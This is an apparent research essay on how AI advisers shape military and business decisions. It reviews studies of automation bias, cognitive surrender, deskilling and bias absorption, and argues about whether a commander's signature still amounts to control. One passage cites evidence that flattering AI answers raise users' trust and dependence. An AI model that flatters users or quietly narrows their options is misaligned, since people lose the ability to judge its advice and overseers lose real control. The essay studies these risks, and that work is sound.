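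This is weak evidence that AI doesn't improve forecasts. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. The gap of about ten percentage points between the hurried groups would be valuable if it were real. Everyone also judged the same two startups, and with a different pair, a wider view might have helped more or done harm.

The increase in breadth is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers told the chatbot to organise its pros and cons by the criteria used in earlier studies, and scored breadth with categories from those same studies. The chatbot was therefore giving people the categories that would raise their scores. In a way, that makes the result more relevant to epistemic capture. People with the chatbot devoted much more of their lists to matters other than customers and marketing, and the share rose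 from 17% to 42% when they had no time limit. A few lines of hidden instructions probably caused much of that shift. These instructions favoured sensible business criteria, but different ones could have directed people's attention elsewhere.

Chatbot users also felt less ownership of their lists, and they felt more overloaded and more pressed for time even when they had no time limit. Under the time limit, they remembered over a quarter fewer of their own points than people without AI did. If commanders react the same way, they will have less of their own reasoning in mind when they judge the advice.

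### Variety between people

Each person's options can become more varied while different people's options become more alike. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) summarises research by Anderson and colleagues in which people who came up with ideas with ChatGPT's help produced ideas similar to one another's. Doshi and Hauser found that stories written with AI help were individually more creative but more alike as a group.

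The startup experiment seems to contradict this, because people with the chatbot produced lists that were further from the average participant's list. However, distance from the average correlated strongly with breadth (0.8), so the lists may have differed mainly because they covered more. Two officers could each bring an unusually broad analysis to a meeting, both taken from the same chatbot. The effect also depends on how people use the software, since someone who repeatedly asks for unusual answers will get more variety than someone who accepts the first one.

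Variety within one set of options matters most for a single headquarters, but variety between people matters more when several headquarters are supposed to check one another.

### Looking for a different problem

To find the fishing harbour, the general needs to see the problem differently. Designers call this reframing. In a standard example, office workers complain that their lift is too slow, but a faster one would be unsafe. Someone realises that the real problem is that waiting is tedious, and improves the waiting area instead.

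Shin and colleagues tested whether AI helps with this. They gave 280 people with design experience one of three everyday problems, such as how a growing office team could keep having lunch together when nobody agreed on where to eat. Some worked alone. Others used GPT-4o in one of three ways: they could ask it for ready-made reframings, chat with it freely or go through a nine-step method with its help. Fifteen expert designers then rated the results for novelty and usefulness without knowing how anyone had produced them.

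AI made no significant difference to either rating, however people used it. Of the 218 participants who had AI, 93 reported trouble building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't new. One complained that the chatbot "can't really grasp the 'why' of it all". It had suggested practical ways to choose a restaurant but missed why the lunches mattered to the team.

Each participant submitted only the two reframings they thought best, so the experiment measured the quality of what people kept. Participants with AI may have considered far more possibilities before choosing. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit but not a small one. GPT-4o was a leading model when the researchers ran the experiment in August 2024 but is now well behind. But the newer models in *MA-Bench* still left out most of the points a planner would have to infer from the documents,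 and the purpose behind an order is often one of those points.

The researchers also conclude that AI widened the gap between experts and novices, whom they separated with a five-question quiz. Among people with AI, experts' reframings were about 12.5% more novel than novices'. The researchers found no significant gap among people without AI, but that group contained only 18 experts, so a similar gap could have gone undetected. The finding is therefore only tentative evidence that experienced planners benefit more from AI than beginners do.

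*When Humans and Large Language Models Collaborate Problem Finding Illuminates* offers a more hopeful view. It argues that people have cognitive limits in finding problems, as they do in solving them, and examines how working with a language model could help. Shin and colleagues' results don't rule out such help. Their participants did about as well with AI as without it, so asking a model for other ways to see the problem did no obvious harm.

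### Two war games with military planners

The closest evidence to the general's situation comes from the US Army War College, which trains senior officers. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 game set in the Pacific, in which a team on a course for theatre army staffs had help from Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start because of problems in earlier games. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed it.

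The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players took thirty minutes to realise this, and even then one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Here AI narrowed the search, because the players spent their time on one bad plan when they could have been looking for others. This was harmful anchoring rather than capture, because they did eventually notice the problem.

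In the other game, earlier that month, Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they weren't simply copying it. But neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. The lead facilitator pointed this out at the end and said students had been leaving Taiwan out of the exercise ever since it became less prominent in the news. Like the commander who overruled the adviser in the rocket example, the strategists rejected the recommendation but still overlooked something it had left out.

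Wilcox and Metcalf go too far when they conclude that a language model by its nature cannot raise a consideration that nothing in the scenario suggests. Taiwan is a well-known topic, and a model would very likely have mentioned it if someone had asked which regional interests the proposal affected. The game shows only that the model didn't mention Taiwan unprompted. If the facilitator is right that students had been leaving Taiwan out anyway, Donovan didn't cause the omission. The AI system failed to widen the discussion, but that doesn't mean it narrowed it.

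The article describes its evidence as "anecdotal and experiential", and it does not compare these teams with others that played the same games without AI. It adds to the business experiments a case in which trained officers, working as a team on a military problem, fixed on an AI system's first answer.

### From students to commanders

The studies measured different things, and their results conflict less than they seem to.

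| Study | Number | Variety | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | 30 times more options with AI | No figure reported | Similar accuracy on a set task, with some unworkable plans |
| DASH-3 | Many plans in under a minute | No figure reported | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people, on set tasks |
| *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* | More options with AI | Less strategic focus if AI helped define the problem | Depends on what the company needed |
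| *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* | Fixed at two startups | More kinds of pros and cons considered | No clear change in forecasts |
| Shin and colleagues | Fixed at two reframings | No clear change in novelty | No clear change in usefulness |
| Wilcox and Metcalf | Not counted | Not counted | One plan ignored resources, and one discussion omitted Taiwan |

Military and business experiments strongly support the claim that AI increases the number of options, and newer models will make plans even easier to produce. The evidence on variety is mixed, partly because researchers have measured it in such different ways. AI does very well at producing options that fit the problem when somebody has already stated it correctly, but nobody has shown that AI reliably helps people discover that they have stated it wrongly.

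It is unclear how far the business results apply to commanders, because a general has decades of experience and a staff who may object, and most of the students and managers had neither. Experience might protect the general from a poor frame. But DASH-3 showed how much trained people can struggle with problems outside their speciality, and a senior commander faces many of those. The War College players also fixed on Donovan's plan even though they worked in a team.

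Real planning also takes days, while the startup experiment gave some people three minutes per company. More time gives officers more chances to question the mission, but the work they do in that time also gives them more reasons not to. A student loses nothing by abandoning a diagnosis, but a staff that has built and wargamed three plans on a restated mission would have to start again, perhaps with six of its ten days gone.

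The business experiments are therefore a better guide to where AI might narrow a commander's thinking than to how often it will, or by how much. If people search for solutions close to the first description of the problem they read, a better model will give them a better starting point, but they will still search close to it. The port adviser could produce 300 ways to reopen the port and, if asked, 300 ways to get food into the city, but in the experiments so far, people have had to think of that second request themselves.

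## How reliance on an adviser deepens over time

A general may be less likely to ask for other ways of getting food into the city if the adviser has been useful before. One who checked the first plans closely might check the tenth set less closely and the fiftieth hardly at all. Most experiments cover only the start of this process, when a person receives one piece of advice and decides what to do with it.

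### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

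In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people who worked alone solved 45.8% of the problems. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened it for just over half of the problems, and when they did, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to help them reason. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

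The 79.8% figure probably overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot. Its wrong answers were the ones that many people reach unaided, so some who agreed with it would have made the same mistake anyway. The 14-percentage-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. If right and wrong advice were equally common, people with the chatbot would solve about 51% of the problems, slightly more than people without it.

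The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. Without the chatbot, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. Hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the problems when its advice was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. They gained more from good advice than unhurried users did, and lost less from bad advice, because they were less accurate on their own. A headquarters under pressure may therefore have good reason to rely on its adviser.

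In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance at $20 for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they also solved many more problems unaided (64.2% against 42.4%), so they had more correct answers to lose by following bad advice. Bad advice left them about 19 points below their unaided score, compared with 12 points for the other group. The experiment can't separate the effects of money and feedback. Commanders have far stronger incentives than these participants did, but they rarely find out within seconds whether a plan was right.

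The three experiments and a small extra online sample included 1,372 people in total. Averaged over the studies, the pattern was much the same as in the first. The experiments don't support the stronger claim in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) that people spend "less and less time" scrutinising a language model's answers, and rely on them even when they know the answers are wrong. Each person answered seven questions in one sitting, and accepting a wrong answer doesn't mean that someone knew it was wrong.

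### Cadets and senior officers

In a different experiment, future army officers followed bad advice much less often. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin asked 236 West Point cadets to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to check the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

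The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people could verify the answer from the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age, practice scores and familiarity with AI. The cadets also responded more to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when it had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public's rate was almost the same in both cases.

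The cadets rejected correct advice from the AI about as often as the public did (44.4% of trials against 45.1%), so their advantage was specific to bad advice. That advantage rests on few cases, since cadets made this kind of error only 20 times. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suspect that West Point's training helped, but their study could not test this.

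The order of events may explain much of the difference between the two sets of experiments. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chatbot before they had thought about the problem. The cadets and the public worked in human-first order, meaning they recorded their own judgement before they saw the adviser's, and they had the evidence in front of them. A general reading three finished plans has neither advantage unless the staff arrange otherwise.

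Most of those cadets are decades away from being able to command a campaign. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much closer, in October 2023. Each officer read nine randomly generated descriptions of an AI technology that the Army uses in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control, but 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths made the largest difference, with trust falling to 0.47 when they were highest. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

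These officers clearly would not trust a technology just because it used AI. But the descriptions told them how precise each technology was and how many civilians it would kill, whereas people who use an adviser aren't told how many good plans it leaves out. People may also behave differently in a headquarters than their survey answers suggest. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey taken at one time can't show how trust changes.

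### When people refuse good advice

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output and relied on their own mistaken judgement. A military that learned only from this case would train its crews to trust the machine more, the opposite of what it would do if it had learned only from the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

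Doctors have also failed to benefit from good advice in calmer conditions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently did not adopt most of its better answers. So people don't generally defer to AI, and a headquarters that starts using an AI adviser may at first ignore its advice too often.

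### Trust built by uneventful use

Most of these experiments lasted only minutes, but a commander may work with the same adviser for a year or more. If nothing goes visibly wrong, checking its work will start to look like a waste of effort. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied.

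A more accurate adviser can make people less watchful and still be the better choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adviser is wrong 20% of the time and its users catch half of its mistakes, so 10% of its answers are uncaught mistakes. A better adviser is wrong only 5% of the time, but its users have relaxed and catch only a tenth of its mistakes, so 4.5% of its answers are uncaught mistakes. Users are better off overall with the second adviser, but they have lost most of their ability to catch mistakes, including any that are catastrophic.

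Sometimes people should stop intervening altogether. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the best angle for a safe take-off, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's manual tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely. The pilots have good reason to rely on the computer, because a launch succeeds or fails within seconds and the Navy has seen a great many of them. A general, by contrast, might approve a few major plans in a year, and people may argue for decades about whether they were good.

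Trust can also fall. Lushenko cites research showing that people who start with high trust in AI lose some of it as they see the system make errors. A staff will trust an adviser less after its plan sends ships into an uncleared channel. But if the plan leaves out the fishing harbour and nobody notices, their trust won't fall.

An adviser might also gain trust because it is pleasant to use. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering answers made users trust AI models more and depend on them more. That study concerned conflicts between people, not military plans, but a general who keeps hearing that the plan is excellent may also come to trust the adviser for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

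### Losing the skill to do without

Doctors who perform colonoscopies provide some of the best evidence on skill loss, because they do the same measurable task hundreds of times. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. In one randomised trial in Sánchez's review, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of examinations with the software, compared with 40.4% without it.

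A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues tested how well doctors who had become used to such software worked without it. It compared 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies by 19 doctors, some done before the software came into routine use and some after. The detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez classes this as a signal and not a demonstrated effect, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients.

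A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
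|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their performance once they lost it was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than before they had used it. The experienced doctors' performance barely changed at any stage, and their results are precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, at least on the Norwegian measure.

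The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors' rate included adenomas of any size, but the Norwegian measure excluded the smallest polyps, which are easy to miss and which software is good at finding. The Norwegian doctors also used the software for only 69 to 312 examinations each. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final stage, so the trial provides little evidence about them individually.

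Spotting a polyp is also a very different skill from working out what a military operation is for. Doctors look for polyps several times a day, while even a busy general rarely plans a campaign. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (2026) that commanders acquire their judgement by exercising it. They focus on what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. If AI advisers take over the work that trains this ability, experienced officers will lose some of it and their successors may never develop it.

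The argument is plausible, but Brittain-Hale and Soldaat don't measure any officer's judgement. Their worry about successors seems more serious than their worry about experienced officers, because someone who once had a skill may notice that it has weakened. A young officer who has only ever edited an adviser's mission analysis has nothing to compare it with.

AI could also give officers more practice than they get now. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) reports that a November 2025 war game with AI at the US Army's Command and General Staff College got through more work and led novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply. An officer who plans twenty simulated campaigns with an AI opponent might learn more than one who plans two without it. The benefit would depend on whether the officer or the software analysed the mission.

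### Absorbing the adviser's bias

A person can keep practising a skill and still pick up the adviser's habits. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people a group of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on those answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

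The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were so noisy. When a learning system can't find a reliable pattern, it can still score slightly better by favouring the more common answer. In an extreme version of the test, Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it learned to answer "more sad" every time.

New participants then did the task with the biased network. In each round, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 rounds with it, 56.3% of their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that round, were "more sad". In the final block, 61.4% were. People who did the same task with answers from other humans did not become more biased.

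This is closer to capture than anything in the experiments on single decisions, because people's own judgement had changed, not just their willingness to accept advice. Glickman and Sharot also found that people often did not realise how much the AI had influenced them. Throughout, participants had given their own judgement before seeing the AI's. That order may protect the current decision, but after a year with an adviser, a general's initial opinion may itself have been learned from the adviser.

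*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, in which a biased AI helped people with a simulated medical diagnosis. People could do the task well by themselves, and the AI's errors were easy to see, but they still copied its bias and continued to do so after the AI was gone. The newer paper found that warning people about possible errors reduced how much of the bias they picked up. In hiring experiments that *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) summarises, people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly.

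The influence can also improve people's judgment, as it did for participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments who worked with an accurate AI. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people who began with similar gender stereotypes shifted towards whatever bias the simulated AI had, which strengthened the stereotype in some cases and reversed it in others.

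Evidence from outside the laboratory is less alarming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87 across question types. The models had presumably learned from the same news and public debate as the forecasters, so they had little new bias to pass on. The paper suggests that AI may instead act as a "bias lock" by confirming mistakes that people would otherwise have corrected. This is an interpretation, because a correlation from before ChatGPT can't show what forecasters would later have corrected.

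Nobody knows whether people absorb a decision frame the way they absorb a tendency to see sad faces. Glickman and Sharot's task had two possible answers and 300 quick repetitions, while a planning problem may have dozens of features that never recur together. But an adviser that scores every plan for speed, casualties and risk does repeat its criteria. After enough briefings, a general might list the same three when asked what makes a good plan.

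### Organisations that rebuild themselves around the tool

Even a general with excellent judgement needs staff to draw up a rival plan, and an organisation that trusts its software will want fewer of them. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has reportedly used Maven to do targeting work with a staff of 20. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that a comparable cell during the 2003 invasion of Iraq needed more than 2,000 support staff. Both figures are for targeting, but the settings were very different, and the gap doesn't show that anyone was dismissed. Still, commanders are unlikely to keep anything like 2,000 staff once 20 can do the job.

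Procedures change too. The article on the staff college war game, republished by Defense.info, argues that AI-based war games must become the default in all of the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year. It compares this to the adoption of the military decision-making process three decades ago. If the Army agrees, officers will learn to plan with AI as standard practice, just as earlier officers learned the seven steps of that process.

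Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that standing procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The excess trust would then come from a decision by senior leaders, and an officer who followed the procedure would show no automation bias. Teaching that officer to be sceptical wouldn't help much if the timetable allowed only two hours for planning because the software needs two minutes.

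In principle, an organisation could use the time it saves to think harder. Kahn writes that AI could, "in a perfect world", free people from technical detail so they can concentrate on strategic choices. A headquarters might keep its planners and have half of them look for options the adviser missed. But it would have to justify their salaries every year, which would become harder as the adviser seemed to perform better.

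Cutting staff produces dependence at first, because the people who made the cuts know what they gave up. That dependence could become capture as those people are replaced. Suppose the general in the port example remembers when twelve planners spent a week planning a mission, work that four people and an adviser now do in a day. The general's successor has seen only the new arrangement. By the time a third general takes over, nobody in the building remembers that the staff used to write their own restated mission, because the people who knew have left rather than forgotten.

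### Mistakes that leave no record

Armed forces review their operations and learn from them, but these reviews may never expose a bad adviser, because they can record only what people did. A review can record the failure of a bad plan that the adviser recommended and the commander followed, but not how a good plan would have turned out if the adviser had included it.

In the rocket example, the commander chose Plan B. Suppose the rockets stopped, and the reviewers recorded a success with some regrettable civilian deaths. Plan E might have stopped the rockets with far fewer deaths, but no one could learn that from the record. The review could even count in the adviser's favour, because the adviser put a successful plan on the list.

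The same thing would happen over many operations. Suppose two advisers each support 100 operations, of which 90 succeed. The first always shows the best plan. The second leaves it out 20 times, but each time another plan on the list still succeeds, with greater losses. Both advisers have a 90% success rate, so nobody could tell them apart by that figure. Their casualty figures might differ, but only someone who knew how many casualties the better plan would have caused could interpret them.

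Recommendation software, such as programs that suggest films or products, has a similar problem. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that users give feedback only on the items the software recommends. If developers train the next version on that feedback, the gaps in the data grow. If they also test it on that feedback, the software looks better than it is, because the test data has the same gaps. An armed force that retrained its adviser on past operations would have the same difficulty.

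Medicine can partly escape the problem because some missed cases show up later. A woman whose scan looked clear may develop symptoms before her next appointment, and doctors can count such cancers. In a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening with more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez describes, there were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. The researchers could therefore check that AI support did not lead to more missed cancers than standard reading. Commanders get no comparable evidence about plans they never saw.

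An option left off the adviser's list occasionally resurfaces. An ally might land food at the fishing harbour, or a historian might ask years later why nobody used it. A disaster can also prompt an inquiry that looks beyond the listed plans. But plans that are merely worse than they could have been seldom lead to inquiries, and an adviser with slightly wrong priorities would tend to produce plans of this kind.

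### How quickly reliance could grow

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these hidden mistakes and growing trust could combine. Reliance here is the chance that a commander accepts the adviser's list without asking what is missing. It starts at 0.30, and each planning cycle without visible trouble closes 10% of the remaining gap to 1. Reliance is 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.37 after the first such cycle and 1 − 0.7 × 0.9ⁿ after *n* cycles, so it reaches 0.76 after ten.

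Suppose the adviser leaves out the best plan in 20% of cycles, and this rate never changes. The last column of the table shows that 20% multiplied by the commander's reliance.

| Uneventful cycles completed | Reliance | Chance that the best plan is missing and nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 18% |

The software is as good after ten cycles as at the start, but its omissions are two and a half times as likely to go unquestioned. By then it will have left out the best plan twice on average, and both of those cycles will have counted as uneventful. If the commander had discovered the omissions, say in the fourth and eighth cycles, and halved their reliance each time, their reliance after ten cycles would have been 0.37 instead of 0.76.

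Nobody has measured the 10%, and the real figure could be close to zero for a suspicious commander. Reliance might also level off well below 1. High reliance is not the same as capture, because a commander whose reliance is 0.91 might know that they had stopped asking. The model also assumes that the commander treats every quiet cycle as evidence that the list is complete. After ten successes, a more careful commander would conclude only that the plans on the list tend to work.

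### What nobody has measured

No published study has followed real commanders and their staffs over months of work with an AI adviser. Glickman and Sharot observed drift in people's judgements, but their participants were looking at faces. The colonoscopy studies followed professionals for months or years, but somebody else had defined the problem they worked on. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes to complete. The claim that frequent reliance can lead to capture is therefore an inference from several kinds of evidence, each of which covers only part of it.

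Armed forces are best placed to fill this gap, but they show little sign of trying. Defense One found little evidence in March 2026 that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users. A former senior official who had worked on bringing AI into combat suggested that the urgency of the rollout was the reason. NATO's commander for transformation, the French admiral Pierre Vandier, told the same outlet that people who use AI more will use their brains "in a different way" and need to remain able to criticise what it produces.

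The companies that build the models may know even less about this than the armed forces do. Anthropic officials learned only afterwards that military planners had used the company's tools to prepare the raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026.

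## Whether a captured decision-maker is still in control

A general who has worked with the same adviser for years still signs every order and can refuse to sign. Officials tend to treat this as proof of control, as Admiral Cooper did when he promised that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The argument that a signature proves much less has three premises and a conclusion:

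1. People control a decision only if they have a real choice among alternatives.
2. An AI adviser can fix which alternatives reach them.
3. A captured person cannot reconstruct the alternatives that the adviser removed.
4. So a captured person's formal approval is not control.

Whether a decision-maker is still in control depends largely on what counts as a "real" choice. A workable reading is that people have a real choice when they can judge whether the options in front of them are the ones that matter. A general who asks about other harbours and learns that there are none has a real choice, even if only one plan is left to accept or refuse. Picking Plan B over A and C is a choice among alternatives, but it may not be a real choice in this sense. Requiring that the general see every feasible plan would go too far, because no commander has ever had that, with or without software.

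Ji (2026) defends a similar idea in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for making a big, often irreversible decision while fully aware of the alternative being given up. People can also drift into such a decision through inertia or "procedural momentum". Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting look like opting, even when people have many options, by presenting some futures as realistic and making others less visible. The paper is conceptual and mostly about life choices such as careers, but procedural momentum also affects a staff that has three finished plans and a deadline.

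### Deferring to a better judge

People often give up their own judgement for good reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on their own reasons by following its instructions than by working out what to do themselves. The instruction then replaces their weighing of those reasons. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended this argument to belief. On her account, a person may adopt someone else's belief if they conscientiously judge that doing so is more likely to get them to the truth than thinking it through alone.

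A general who accepts the adviser's tide forecast without recalculating it meets both tests. The general still controls the operation, because they know what they have delegated and can take it back if ships start running aground.

Zagzebski's account does not cover a captured general, who has never judged the adviser's framing trustworthy because they haven't noticed it. Raz's test is easier to pass because it depends on whether following the authority actually works better, so a captured general whose adviser frames problems well might pass it.

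But Raz also describes errors that such a general could not catch. He writes that people may reject a clearly mistaken instruction, but that a great mistake need not be a clear one. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the mistake is clear even if it is tiny. An answer that is wrong by thousands may look fine to anyone who doesn't redo the sum. Similarly, sending ships into an uncleared channel would be a clear mistake, but leaving out the fishing harbour could be a much greater mistake that the general would find only by redoing the mission analysis.

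Deference can be rational, and a captured general may even get good results by deferring. But a person who defers remains in control only while they can tell when to stop.

### Setting the aims beforehand

A commander can also exercise control before any options exist. If the commander in the rocket example had first told the adviser to weight military effect and restraint equally, the adviser's top three plans would have been E, D and B. The commander could then have approved E without reading the others, and the choice would still have been the commander's own.

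In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and someone involved must understand both the system and their own moral responsibility for what it does. Neither condition requires a person to choose from a list at the end.

This objection shows that control does not always require a choice among alternatives. But it applies only if the commander's aims determine the options, so it does little to show that a captured commander is in control. In the port example, nobody had told the adviser that the port was a way of getting food in. Even a commander who set the aims carefully three years ago may be no better off if a new model now interprets them differently.

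### Asking for more options

The commander in the rocket example could have seen options D and E by asking for the rest of the list. An adviser therefore limits the options only for people who don't ask for more, so its power seems fairly fragile.

Being free to ask for other plans helps most when someone suspects that one is missing, and captured people don't suspect this. Their requests also tend to keep the adviser's framing, as when a general whose adviser has defined the problem as reopening the port asks for ten more plans to reopen it. The premise that the adviser fixes the alternatives therefore still holds, but the effect depends on both the adviser and the person using it, so the same software could limit one general's alternatives and widen another's.

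### Partial capture and partial control

Capture comes in degrees, depending on how much prompting a person would need to think of a missing option. Control presumably comes in degrees too, so it is too blunt to conclude that approval "is not control".

Control also varies from one part of a decision to another. A general who has absorbed the idea that the port is the objective may still decide freely when the force sails, how large a reserve to hold and whether the expected casualties are acceptable. They can call off the whole operation. But they don't control the choice of objective, because they don't see it as a choice.

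The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a captured person lacks control over the parts of a decision that the adviser has framed. This means that a human signature doesn't guarantee control, but a human veto still has some value, because someone who can't think of Plan E can refuse Plan A as too brutal.

### Should the human step back?

Some people would argue that control is overrated because human judgement is the weaker part of the system, and they have good evidence. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those of formulas and other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the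 two alone. The doctors who did worse with GPT-4's help than GPT-4 did alone are an example.

War should make the human's judgement even less reliable. Commanders are tired and frightened, and some of them want revenge. The crew of the Vincennes overrode a machine that was right. If the adviser has better judgement, each human correction is more likely to add an error than to remove one, and other people die for the sake of the commander's independence. On this view, everyone is better off when a good adviser captures a mediocre general.

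This case depends on knowing which judge is better, which is hard to establish for strategic decisions. Researchers can compare doctors with software because thousands of diagnoses turn out right or wrong. Even if historians could agree on whether each strategic decision was right, there would be too few decisions to compare. Suppose the adviser is right 70% of the time and a general 60%. Detecting that difference would take about 350 decisions by each (for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level). A general who approves three major plans a year would need almost 120 years to make that many. More capable models don't remove this difficulty, because there would still be too few outcomes to score.

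Simulations provide more data, but, like the Air Force's viability scores, they can't establish who is better at choosing the mission.

The lack of a track record counts against generals too. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and people have had long practice with good feedback. High command offers little of either. So the reply shows only that nobody yet has grounds for eliminating disagreement between the general and the adviser, as capture does, and not that the general should prevail. A general can also defer on some questions and not others. Tide forecasts, fuel estimates and ship identification all have track records, so a general can hand those over and still decide what the operation is for.

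### Lavender

The best-known dispute over whether human approval amounts to control concerns the Israeli army's Lavender system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, and officers said the main check was whether the target was a man. According to the report, the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

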